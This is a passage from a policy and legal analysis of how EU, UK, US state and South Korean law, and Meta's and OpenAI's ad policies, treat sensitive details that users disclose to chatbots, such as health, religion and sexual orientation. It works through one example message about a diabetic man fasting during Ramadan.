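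A lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons objected that the draft was too rigid. He argued that by ruling out explicit consent, the EDPB risked disproportionate results and might prevent legitimate uses of data in specialised sectors. For example, a forum for people with a rare disease might want to show paid invitations to drug trials to members who had asked for them.

That is a reasonable criticism of the policy but a weak argument against the EDPB's reading, because Article 26(3) contains no exception for consent. The consultation drew 33 responses, over half from companies and business associations (EDPB, 2026), and the Board kept its position. Its view isn't final, because interpreting the DSA is up to the courts and the authorities that enforce it.

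### Is ChatGPT an online platform?

Under the DSA, an online platform is a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Facebook fits this definition because users post things for others to see. ChatGPT stores the man's message but shows it to no other user, so on an ordinary reading, a private conversation with a chatbot falls outside the definition. The DSA's preamble excludes even private messaging between people, since the sender chooses a limited number of recipients.

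Some features come closer to being a platform. Users can share ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI's policy mentions services where people post and comment. But the definition excludes public features that are minor and purely ancillary to another service, unless the company has combined them to avoid the rules. Even if one of these features is a platform, an ad below a private answer appears outside that platform.

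Under a different part of the DSA, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, as announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It designated Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms on the same day. Both categories are for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. All three companies have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation.

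The ban in Article 26(3) is not among those duties, because it binds platforms and not search engines. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation has other consequences for advertising. OpenAI will have to include its ad system when it assesses the risks its service creates, and publish a searchable archive of its ads. The archive must include the main criteria used to target each ad at particular groups, so researchers may be able to see whether advertisers are targeting people who are ill or fasting.

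It is uncertain how much this will achieve. The European Commission *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes in its abstract that the DSA has so far failed to clarify how well large platforms prevent harm from their ad systems.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that ChatGPT's chat function does not always search the web, which is why the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The designation doesn't appear to separate chat from search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate chat separately.

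For now, European law bans Reddit from using a profile of someone's illness to choose their ads, even with explicit consent, but the ban probably doesn't apply to a standalone chatbot. Whether it applies depends on where the ad appears, so if a social media company used people's chats with its assistant to choose ads in their feeds, the ban would cover those ads.

This difference is hard to justify by the risk to users. The DSA's preamble warns that targeted ads can appeal to people's vulnerabilities, and calls online platforms particularly sensitive environments for such ads. Chatbots that answer questions about illness and failing marriages seem at least as sensitive. The more likely explanation is that the EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT launched.

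The GDPR might narrow the gap. Wünschelbaum argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that laws like the DSA can shape what counts as a "legitimate" interest under the GDPR and what people can reasonably expect. A regulator could therefore doubt that a chatbot company has a legitimate interest in ads that would be unlawful on Reddit. The company could reply that legislators chose to ban such ads only on platforms. Neither argument affects ads based on explicit consent, where the gap matters most, because Article 9 of the GDPR already prohibits the profiling without such consent.

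### Political advertising

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers political advertising, including ads for parties and candidates and other ads designed to influence a vote or a law. Its targeting rules apply whether or not a service is an online platform, so they would cover political ads in a chatbot.

A company may use personal data to target political ads online only if it meets three conditions:

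- it collected the data from the person concerned
- that person explicitly consented to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- the targeting does not involve profiling with special category data

Consent is therefore required, but it cannot lift the ban on profiling with sensitive data. A party could not target Muslim voters using a profile built from the man's questions about Ramadan, even if he had agreed to political ads. His husband has additional protection, because the company got his details from someone else. The Regulation also prohibits such targeting of people at least a year below voting age.

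OpenAI does not currently accept political ads in ChatGPT, so for that service these rules would matter only if it changed its policy.

### A grocery ad below the meal plan

The bans for platforms and political ads both concern profiling. A company might try to avoid them with contextual advertising, which selects ads based only on what the user is discussing at that moment. Personalised advertising, by contrast, uses information held about the person, such as past chats or clicks.

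The GDPR's definition of profiling doesn't match this distinction exactly. It covers any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or economic situation. It doesn't require a stored history, so a single message could be enough.

An ad for porridge oats below the man's meal plan would be a fairly clear case of contextual advertising, because the system can select it based only on the chat's topic, breakfast. An ad for a halal grocer's Ramadan hamper would be harder to classify.

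The grocer could point out that a magazine might print the same hamper ad beside a Ramadan recipe without knowing anything about its readers. The chatbot company might also keep no record of the match and show the same ad to anyone who typed the same words. The DSA's preamble mentions contextual advertising as a distinct method, and the EDPB accepts in its draft that some ads involve no profiling.

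But the man's message, unlike a recipe page, is about himself. If the system shows him the hamper because he said he was fasting, it is using his probable religion to predict what he will buy. That resembles the EDPB's example of religion inferred from food purchases, though that example involves shopping habits, and so more than one purchase.

A test could compare his message with one from a teacher preparing a lesson who asks what people eat before dawn during Ramadan. If both see the hamper ad, the system is probably matching a topic. If only the man sees it, the system is distinguishing people who fast from people who are merely curious, which looks much more like profiling. Language models can easily make this distinction. OpenAI's generic ads also use location and time of day, and someone who asks for breakfast ideas at 4 a.m. during Ramadan may reveal that they are fasting without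 saying so.

Article 9 applies even if the hamper ad is contextual, because it covers all processing of special category data, not only profiling. OpenAI's legitimate interest in generic ads is therefore not enough, and OpenAI would need explicit consent from both men before using their fast to choose an ad.

A company can mostly avoid this problem by keeping ads away from sensitive conversations, as OpenAI says it does. On a strict reading of the law, checking messages for sensitive content also needs an exception, but a regulator would have little reason to pursue a company for a check that only stops ads from appearing.

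Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows the use of special category data for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In its draft, the EDPB says that choosing an ad can be such a decision, depending partly on how intrusive the profiling is and whether the company exploits known vulnerabilities. An ad for a hamper is unlikely to qualify, but a casino ad shown to someone who has just described a gambling addiction might.

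The distinction between contextual and personalised advertising may soon matter more. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would let companies use cookies to measure contextual ads without the user's consent. That would give companies another reason to call their ads contextual.

### The three purposes compared

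The table covers an ordinary consumer chatbot and uses the legal bases OpenAI gives. The last column lists only bans that apply even with consent.

| Purpose | Legal basis | Exception needed for sensitive data | Right to refuse | Outright bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service operation | Contract | Explicit consent | Withdraw explicit consent or stop using the service | None specific to this purpose |
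| Model training | Legitimate interest | Explicit consent | Object, giving reasons; many companies also offer a switch | None specific to this purpose |
| Contextual ads | Legitimate interest | Explicit consent | Object without giving reasons | None, unless choosing the ad involves profiling |
| Personalised ads | Consent | Explicit consent | Withdraw consent at any time | Profiling with special category data, for ads on online platforms and for political ads anywhere |

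European law treats advertising more strictly partly because advertising uses information about a person to influence that same person. Training on the man's message slightly changes a model for everyone, but a targeted ad may reach him just after he has described his illness. In *From chatbots to adbots*, Privacy International warned in 2024 that chat logs could be valuable to advertisers because people reveal so much in them, including in questions about their health.

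In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU said that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to personalise ads with their data unless they consent. Targeted ads can also reveal information about users to the advertiser. If the halal grocer's ad appears only to people who are fasting, anyone who clicks on it tells the grocer something about their religion, even though OpenAI gives advertisers only aggregate reports.

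The objection is that training can also harm people, because staff may read their chats, someone may steal copies or the model may memorise them. Privacy International raised the reuse of chats for training in the same passage as advertising. Any one user is less likely to be harmed this way than to see an unwanted ad, but the harm is harder to reverse. A company can stop using the man's diabetes to target ads as soon as he objects, but it can't easily undo training.

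That is a good reason to give people an equally strong right to refuse training before it starts, even if the bans on certain ads remain stricter. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal includes an unconditional right to object to the use of personal data for AI development, which would bring the rules on training closer to those on advertising.

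## What protects the same disclosures outside the European Union?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR. It has federal laws for particular industries, a consumer protection agency that pursues deceptive companies, and a growing number of state privacy laws, so protection depends on where the user lives. If the man who asked about breakfast lives in Baltimore, state law gives special protection to information about both his diabetes and his religion, but if he lives in Seattle, only the information about his diabetes gets that protection.

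### Why HIPAA rarely applies

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information only when particular organisations hold it. It binds health plans, most health care providers, clearinghouses that process health data for them, and "business associates", the companies that handle patients' information on behalf of any of these.

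*Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016), from the US health department (HHS), includes an example close to the man's situation. A woman enters her own blood glucose readings in an app on her phone. HIPAA does not bind the app's developer, because the developer is not working for her doctor or insurer. The same would be true if her doctor had recommended the app, or if she had asked for a connection that fetched her test results. In another example, a developer makes one version of an app for a health plan and sells another directly to consumers, and HIPAA covers only the health plan's version.

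The same pattern applies to chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic take on HIPAA duties when they sign business associate contracts with hospitals, as MedCity News (2026) explains, and HHS can penalise them for violations. They have no such duties towards people with consumer accounts. HIPAA would probably protect the man's question if he asked it in his hospital's own chatbot, but it doesn't protect it in his free ChatGPT account.

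HIPAA also stops protecting health information once an app that HIPAA doesn't cover receives it at the patient's direction, according to HHS's *FAQs* (2019), though the hospital's own copy stays protected. Other federal rules may still apply. HHS's *Developer Portal* lists several for health apps, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used two of them against companies that passed health data to advertising firms. An article excerpted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) is therefore right that HIPAA stops hospitals, but not OpenAI, from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser, but it overstates the gap in federal law when it says OpenAI "faces no such federal constraint today".

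### California: a right to limit

Since 2023, Californians have been able to tell a business to limit its use of their "sensitive personal information". Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), this includes information that reveals religious beliefs, ethnic origin, immigration status or union membership. The definition also covers information "collected and analyzed" concerning a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, but it does not list political opinions.

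California's list of sensitive personal information includes the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient. The California Privacy Protection Agency's one-page summary, *What Is “Personal Information”?*, also gives chats as an example. A chatbot company is surely the intended recipient of what people type to its chatbot, so it might argue that those chats are not sensitive.

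But the exception applies only to the category for messages, not to the categories for religion and health. If it applied to them too, a health questionnaire that someone filled in for a company would not be sensitive, and the health category would lose most of its purpose. The better reading is that the man's message is not sensitive under the message category, but the fast still counts as sensitive because it reveals his religion. The message category matters more when a user connects an email account or pastes in a friend's texts, because the friend did not write them for the chatbot company.

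Even for sensitive information, the company may go ahead until the user asks it to stop, and then has up to 15 business days to comply. Some uses may continue regardless:

- providing the service that an average user would reasonably expect
- short-term use, including non-personalised ads during the current interaction, if the company builds no profile and tells no third party
- maintaining or improving the company's own service
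- any processing that is not meant to infer characteristics about the person

Answering the man easily fits the first of these. Training probably fits the third. A company could also invoke the fourth, because it trains a model to give better answers, not to learn about him. But the regulations' only example of improving a service is much narrower. In it, a car rental company tests its text recognition software on customers' driving licences.

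The company's use must also be necessary, proportionate and compatible with what users expected when they gave the information. Repairing faults in a service the user requested is compatible, but using files from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition probably isn't. Training the next version of the same chatbot seems closer to repairing faults, but the regulations don't address it. OpenAI's training switch therefore gives the man more control than his right to limit does.

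The regulations include an example similar to the halal grocer's ad for a Ramadan hamper. A shop that sells religious books may use customers' interest in religious content to show them contextual ads for other religious merchandise. OpenAI could probably choose the hamper ad based on the current chat without offering a right to limit, as long as it did not reveal the man's religion to the grocer. If it recorded in an advertising profile that he fasts, he could tell it to stop.

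In California, the company's purpose is therefore decisive, unlike in the CJEU's ruling in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. This is close to the use-based approach that CIPL recommends for Europe. That approach avoids restricting useful answers, but a user can't easily check whether a company is analysing a chat to answer it or to learn about its author.

### Washington: consent for health data

The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) because HIPAA does not cover most apps and websites. The act covers information that is linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future health. A company may collect this information only with consent or where necessary to provide something the person has requested. "Collect" includes inferring or otherwise processing the data, so the rule still applies after the company receives a message.

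This exception, which Article 9 of the GDPR lacks, lets the chatbot use the fact that the man has diabetes to plan his breakfast without showing him a consent screen. It doesn't cover Anna, the user's friend with bipolar disorder, because the request has to come from the person whose health is at issue. If Anna is identifiable, the Act, read literally, would require her consent before the chatbot could advise her friend.

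Training is not necessary for the breakfast plan, so the company would need the man's consent. He must give it by a clear affirmative act. Accepting general terms of use does not count, and neither does a training switch that is on by default. The company could instead remove everything that links the text to him, because the Act does not cover properly de-identified data.

OpenAI would also need his consent to show him an ad for a glucose monitor if it chose the ad because of his diabetes, even if it used only the current chat. The Act does not stop OpenAI from choosing the Ramadan hamper ad because he is fasting, or an ad because of his marriage, since neither his faith nor his marriage is health data.

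The Washington State Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* explains that a company's inference about someone's health from their purchases can be health data, even though a purchase of toilet paper ordinarily is not. The same would apply if a chatbot company labelled a user "probably diabetic" after months of questions about low-sugar recipes.

The state attorney general enforces the Act, and individuals can also sue, according to IRMI's *Washington My Health My Data Act Definitions*.

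### Maryland: strict necessity

Maryland has the strictest rule of the three. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a company may collect, process or share sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the person has requested. It may not sell sensitive data at all. The *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (Maryland General Assembly, 2024) counts religious beliefs, sexual orientation and health data as sensitive, so it covers all three facts about the man. Political opinions are not on its list either.

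The rule has no exception for consent. "As drafted, you can't even sell sensitive personal information with consent from the user!" the lawyer Gary Kibel said in AdExchanger's *Don't Sleep On Maryland's Strict New Data Privacy Law*. A company might try to present consent as a request by offering "personalised deals" as a feature that users switch on. The wording leaves some room for that, though a court might well reject this approach if the feature were just advertising under another name.

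The details about diabetes and the fast are strictly necessary for a safe answer. The husband's details are not, but the company can't remove them from the message before it arrives. A separate clause in Maryland's law protects a company's ability to provide a service specifically requested by "a consumer", without requiring that the data be about that consumer. It plausibly covers the husband's details and Anna's, which makes the law more workable here than Washington's or the GDPR.

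Whether the company may train on the message depends on another clause, which permits internal operations that users would reasonably anticipate or that are compatible with the service they requested. The company must demonstrate that this exception applies and that it uses no more data than the purpose requires. It could argue that everyone now expects chatbots to learn from chats, but it would struggle to explain why training a model requires information about this man's marriage.

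Advertising is even harder to justify. The Act's definition of "targeted advertising" excludes ads based on someone's activity within a company's own services, so OpenAI could base ads on past ChatGPT conversations without triggering the rules on targeted ads. The sensitive data rule would still apply, because it covers every kind of processing. OpenAI offers a free plan without ads, which weakens any argument that ads are necessary to maintain the free service because they pay for it.

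The Act took effect in October 2025 but does not apply to processing before 1 April 2026, according to the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024) by the CCIA, a technology trade association. For violations up to April 2027, the state may first give a company at least 60 days to correct the problem. There is little evidence yet of how strictly the state will interpret "strictly necessary".

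| Law | Details it protects in the message | Answering | Training | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | None, in a consumer account | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| California | The fast; the diabetes and marriage if "collected and analyzed" | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed from the current chat; the user can limit profiling |
| Washington | The diabetes | Allowed if necessary | Needs consent | Needs consent if the ad is based on the diabetes |
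| Maryland | All three | Allowed if strictly necessary | Doubtful | Probably prohibited, even with consent |

Connecticut has a more modest rule. A 2025 amendment to its privacy law, effective July 2026, requires companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies not covered by HIPAA to tell people about breaches of their health records. The FTC counts a company's own unauthorised disclosures as breaches.

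In February 2023, the FTC brought its first case under that rule, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had shared users' medications and health conditions with Facebook, Google and other companies despite promising not to. The FTC also alleged that GoodRx had uploaded the contact details of people who bought particular medicines to Facebook to show them health-related ads. Without admitting wrongdoing, GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

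BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new users about their mental health and promised to keep the answers private. According to the FTC, it then gave users' email addresses, IP addresses and health information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to refund customers, and the FTC finalised the order in July 2023.

These cases are close precedents for a chatbot company that promises confidentiality and then sends chats, or facts drawn from them, to an advertising firm. They are much weaker precedents for a company that makes no such promise, keeps the chats, chooses the ads itself and describes this accurately in its policy, because the FTC relied heavily on broken promises in both cases.

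Changing a promise later is riskier. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's decision in November to narrow its promise about health conversations raises a similar question, particularly for conversations people had while the earlier promise applied.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The inquiry mainly concerns the effect on children and teenagers, but the FTC also asked how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. It issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent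 similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

### Why people sue under wiretap laws

An American who thinks a company has misused a sensitive chat often has no privacy statute to sue under. Individuals can't sue under HIPAA. California's privacy law lets them sue over certain data breaches but not over a company's refusal to limit its use of sensitive data. Maryland's Act doesn't let individuals use the state's consumer law to sue over violations, although it leaves other remedies open.

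Wiretap laws are more useful to users. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 prohibits intercepting or recording certain private communications without the consent of everyone involved. People can claim $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost any money, which makes class actions on behalf of thousands of users attractive to lawyers. The claim is also simpler in one respect, because users need to prove how a company obtained the information but not what it later did with it, which may be visible only inside the company.

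This is why so many suits concern code that website owners embed from other companies. In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated the 1967 Act by collecting data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. The users had chosen to share that information with Flo, but not with Meta.

Wiretap claims are weaker against the chatbot company, because a party to a conversation generally can't eavesdrop on it. If the man sends his question to OpenAI, the company doesn't intercept it by later training on it or using it to choose an ad. He has a much better claim if code on the page also sends the question to an analytics firm as he submits it.

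Under wiretap law, a company that supplies chatbots to other businesses may count as either a tool of those businesses or an eavesdropper. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon objected that Google's AI had listened to their calls. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google had the capability to use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, whether or not it did so. Other judges have required evidence of actual use. Under the *Ambriz* approach, a supplier's right to train on conversations can make it an eavesdropper, so wiretap law may restrict training, but only on conversations with other companies' customers.

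### The United Kingdom

The UK's version of the GDPR has the same list of special categories as the EU's and still requires an exception, such as explicit consent, to process such data. But CJEU judgments made after 2020, including *OT*, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* and *Lindenapotheke*, do not bind UK courts, although the courts may take them into account.

Under the ICO's guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends partly on how certain it is and whether the company is drawing it deliberately. The result for the man's message is probably the same as in the EU, because both inferences are strong. In the ICO's view, even a guess based on one question about a church's opening hours could become special category data if the company used it to treat the person differently, for example by showing them religious ads.

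The Digital Services Act does not apply in the UK, so even a social network can use people's sensitive data to profile them if they explicitly consent. But UK users keep the right to object to direct marketing. The campaigner Tanya O'Carroll relied on this right when she sued Meta over targeted ads on Facebook, and the ICO supported her view that such ads are direct marketing. Meta settled in March 2025 by agreeing to stop using her data to target ads at her, so no court ruled on whether the ads were direct marketing.

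### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has its own list of sensitive information, including beliefs, political opinions, health and sex life. A company may process such information only if a law requires or permits it, or if the person consents separately from any other consent. As in the EU, neither legitimate interest nor a contract is enough, so on a strict reading a Korean user would have to give separate consent even for the answer about breakfast.

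The Korean regulator has applied this rule to inferences made for advertising. In November 2024 it fined Meta 21.6 billion won, about $15 million, partly for collecting information on the religion, political views and same-sex marriages of around 980,000 Facebook users without separate consent. Meta had also analysed the pages people liked and the ads they clicked, and created advertising topics related to particular religions and to homosexuality. About 4,000 advertisers had used the information. The case covered both facts that the man's message only implies.

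### Why Meta left these places out

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea (The Independent, *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*). Hersey and Figueiredo (2025) report in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* that Meta confirmed users elsewhere would have no way to opt out. They describe the three exclusions as initial.

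MediaPost's *Meta To Sell Targeted Ads Based On User Interactions With Chatbot* and EMARKETER both attribute the exclusions to stricter privacy laws, but they present this as their own explanation rather than Meta's.

That explanation is plausible. A plan without an opt-out is hard to reconcile with the right to object to direct marketing in the EU and the UK, and Meta had recently been penalized for profiling Koreans without separate consent. But strict rules on sensitive data can't be the whole explanation. Brazil also restricts the use of such data and does not accept legitimate interest as a ground for it, yet Meta did not exempt Brazilians. Meta also says it does not use chats about religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads, so those rules should affect its plan only where its filters fail.

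## How do chatbot companies say they keep sensitive chats out of advertising?

Where the law doesn't settle the question, a chatbot company's own rules determine whether a user sees an ad because of what they wrote. Targeting rules limit which information the company may use to choose an ad. Placement rules limit which conversations an ad may appear beside. Advertiser rules limit which products and businesses may advertise.

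A promise of one kind doesn't imply the others. With only a placement rule, a company could keep ads out of a chat about diabetes but use that chat to advertise a glucose monitor to the same user in an unrelated conversation the next day. A company with only a targeting rule could show a suitcase ad under a message about a miscarriage, as long as it hadn't used the message to choose the ad. An advertiser rule against casinos doesn't stop a lender's ad from reaching someone who has just described their debts.

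### Meta's seven topics

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts, reels and ads they see (Meta, 2025). In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The policy took effect on 16 December and covers both voice and text. MediaPost reports that it also covers pictures and videos that the AI analyses for people wearing Meta's smart glasses.

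The effects can reach beyond Meta's own apps. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that the purposes in Facebook's new privacy policy include personalising ads on Meta Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Meta also deleted a line saying that it would not share identifying details, such as a username, with third parties unless the user had put them in a message to the AI. Users can no longer cite that commitment, though its deletion doesn't prove that Meta shares such details.

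Meta's targeting rule is one sentence in the announcement. It says that it does not show people ads based on conversations about topics such as their:

- religious views
- philosophical beliefs
- political views
- health
- sexual orientation
- racial or ethnic origin
- trade union membership

Meta's list follows Article 9(1) of the GDPR closely but leaves out genetic data, biometric data and sex life. Omitting genetic data makes little difference, since a gene linked to breast cancer would presumably count as health and an ancestry test as ethnic origin. Biometric data are technical records, such as face scans, which people seldom discuss with a chatbot. Omitting sex life does leave a gap, because a woman who asks how to suggest an open marriage to her husband reveals neither an illness nor her sexual orientation. Meta introduces the list with "such as", so it may keep other topics out of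 advertising too, but users can't rely on that.

Meta's rule covers only ads. Meta lists no topics that it excludes when it chooses posts and reels, so a chat about diabetes could fill someone's feed with videos about insulin. Meta has long used people's activity in the feed to choose ads. If the person watches those videos to the end, it is unclear whether Meta would still exclude their interest in diabetes when choosing ads.

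Deccan Chronicle's *Meta to Use AI Chats to Personalize Content, Ads From December* reports that users cannot opt out, but that the policy applies only to people who use Meta AI. They can use their ad preferences to adjust the ads they see. They can also keep WhatsApp chats from affecting Facebook and Instagram by not adding WhatsApp to the same Accounts Center, the page where Meta links a person's accounts. In the announcement, Meta does not name the three places it left out of the policy, but says it hopes to extend the policy everywhere.

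Meta also told Fortune (2025) that ads would not appear inside chatbot conversations. Someone who discusses hiking with Meta AI would therefore see ads for boots later, in a feed, where the connection with the chat is harder to notice.

### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta already used data that other businesses send it about their customers, such as purchases on their websites, for ads. In June, it announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that these data would also shape people's feeds and its AI's answers, starting the following month in the United States and some other countries. A purchase of glucose test strips could therefore influence what Meta AI says about breakfast. The announcement does not mention excluding any sensitive topics.

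Meta also withdrew a setting that let users disconnect such data from their accounts. Users can still choose whether Meta uses the data to personalise ads and other content, but this is a weaker control than disconnecting the data.

In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and buy things for its user. Meta (2026) promises that Muse does not share the user's conversations, or the data in their virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems. This targeting rule is much broader than the one for Meta AI, because it is not limited to a list of topics. Fried (2026) explains in *Meta's new motto* that Meta can afford the rule partly because it expects to earn small transaction fees from Muse.

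Fried also notes that not all of Muse's privacy protections apply to Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. People can use both assistants in WhatsApp, so two chats in the same app may fall under different rules. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* describes Meta's promise as a policy rather than a property of the system, so it depends on Meta keeping its word until the company releases a planned version that it cannot see into.

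### How OpenAI narrowed its placement rule

Unlike Meta, OpenAI puts ads directly below its chatbot's answers, so its main safeguard is a rule about where ads can appear. In January, the company said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It repeated this in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) when the first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February.

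In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies*. It kept blocking them in sensitive conversations. A fair argument for the change is that a ban on ads near anything medical would also cover a question about which toothbrush to buy. But the change also lets OpenAI sell ads in more conversations, and it makes the protection depend on whether OpenAI judges each conversation to be sensitive.

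OpenAI has updated its February post three times but left the old promise unchanged, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, still describes the ads as a test, so the promise would still apply even if OpenAI argued that it covered only "our test". On the same page, OpenAI answers "No" to the question "Will ads appear in sensitive chats?" and gives personal health, mental health and politics as examples.

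The policy of 20 November is less absolute. When deciding whether to show ads, OpenAI considers the subject of a conversation, whether that subject is central and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference to a sensitive matter does not necessarily prevent ads from appearing.

Some of the barred contexts mainly protect advertisers, who don't want their products beside terrorism, erotica or political campaigning. Others protect users. OpenAI does not place ads in conversations that involve:

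- a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend
- significant mental health distress in a specific person
- unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT
- serious vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress, the risk of losing a home, urgent legal trouble or severe money problems

OpenAI's policy is broader than Article 9 in some respects. It covers a bereaved daughter's grief and, if the hardship is serious enough, a €40,000 credit card debt. It also covers what a user says about Anna, the friend with bipolar disorder. Meta's sentence refers to people's conversations about "their" views and health, which might mean only the user's own. OpenAI's policy might also keep ads out of a conversation in which a novelist asks for a scene about a priest with HIV, because OpenAI does not allow ads in a conversation just because it is fictional.

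OpenAI lists no context specifically for religion or sexual orientation. The table compares both companies' wording with Article 9(1), but their protections differ. Meta's rule concerns how it chooses ads, while OpenAI's concerns where ads appear.

| Article 9(1) category | Does Meta exclude it when choosing ads? | Does OpenAI keep ads out of the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | If the condition is "sensitive" or the distress significant |
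| Political opinions | Yes | If the user is campaigning or seeking to persuade |
| Religion or philosophy, ethnic origin, sexual orientation | Yes | Only if the chat centres on a contentious issue |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Not listed |
| Sex life | Not listed | If the content is sexual or erotic |
| Genetic and biometric data | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI gives the contexts where it keeps ads out as examples, so it may keep them out of other conversations too. But it hasn't promised in writing to do so when a user mentions a union meeting while asking for a train time.

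### Which advertisers OpenAI accepts

OpenAI mostly accepts ads for household goods, local services, travel, digital products and education. In the United States, it may also approve individual health advertisers in categories such as health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, dental services, dietary supplements and consumer medical devices. Elsewhere, it generally prohibits ads for health care and medicine.

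The rules for finance and law are similar. OpenAI may approve US advertisers of credit cards, mortgages and personal loans, and it has accepted ads for licensed legal services in the US since August. It prohibits ads for gambling, alcohol, dating apps, sexual health products, political causes, diet pills and debt settlement.

OpenAI says it keeps even approved health ads away from personal health conversations. An approved health insurer's ad could still reach someone who asks how deductibles work, or someone planning a holiday. OpenAI would need a reason beyond the current conversation to show that ad to the holiday planner, and it might find one in the user's earlier chats.

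### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

An advertiser gives OpenAI the ad, a landing page, hints about suitable conversations and its targeting choices. OpenAI's system compares these with the content and apparent intent of the current chat, and may also use general location and language. If several ads qualify, it ranks them partly by relevance and partly by the advertisers' bids. The system is separate from the model that writes the answer, and OpenAI says ads do not influence answers.

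If the user has personalised ads switched on, the ad system can draw on ChatGPT's personalised answers as well as past chats and memories. For example, a user might ask only for snack ideas, and the answer might mention diabetes because it was stored in ChatGPT's memory.

One switch controls all ad personalisation, and a second controls only the use of past chats and memory. Users can also delete the data used for ads, though OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days afterwards. Temporary Chats have no ads.

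OpenAI says advertisers get only aggregate reports and never receive chats, memories, names, IP addresses or sensitive information about users. But if someone messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages.

That promise limits what OpenAI shares, but not what it uses itself. Neither its ad policies nor its help page contains a targeting rule like Meta's that would stop a sensitive chat or memory from influencing an ad in a different conversation. In February, OpenAI mentioned "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" but did not describe them. It may well exclude sensitive memories in practice. For users with personalised ads, the lack of a targeting rule is still the largest gap in the published rules, because the placement rule covers only the conversation where the ad appears, not the one that led to it.

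Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have more protection because OpenAI does not yet offer them personalised ads. When it asks users to opt in, those who decline will still get ads based on the current topic (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*).

### The example message under both sets of rules

Suppose the man with diabetes lives in Chicago and asks Meta AI what he and his husband should eat before dawn. Meta's exclusion for health clearly covers the diabetes. The fast probably comes under "religious views", though fasting is a practice and he hasn't expressed a view. It is less clear whether the marriage is covered, because he mentions his husband only in passing and the conversation is not about sexual orientation in the ordinary sense. The CJEU treats such implied facts as sensitive, but Meta does not say whether it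 does.

Meta says it doesn't use "those topics" for ads, which could mean that it ignores the whole conversation or only the sensitive parts. If it ignores only the sensitive parts, it could still record an interest in cooking and show the user an ad for porridge oats on Instagram. That would be fairly harmless, but recording an interest in dates and halal meat would reveal much about the user's religion, which the exclusion is meant to keep out of advertising.

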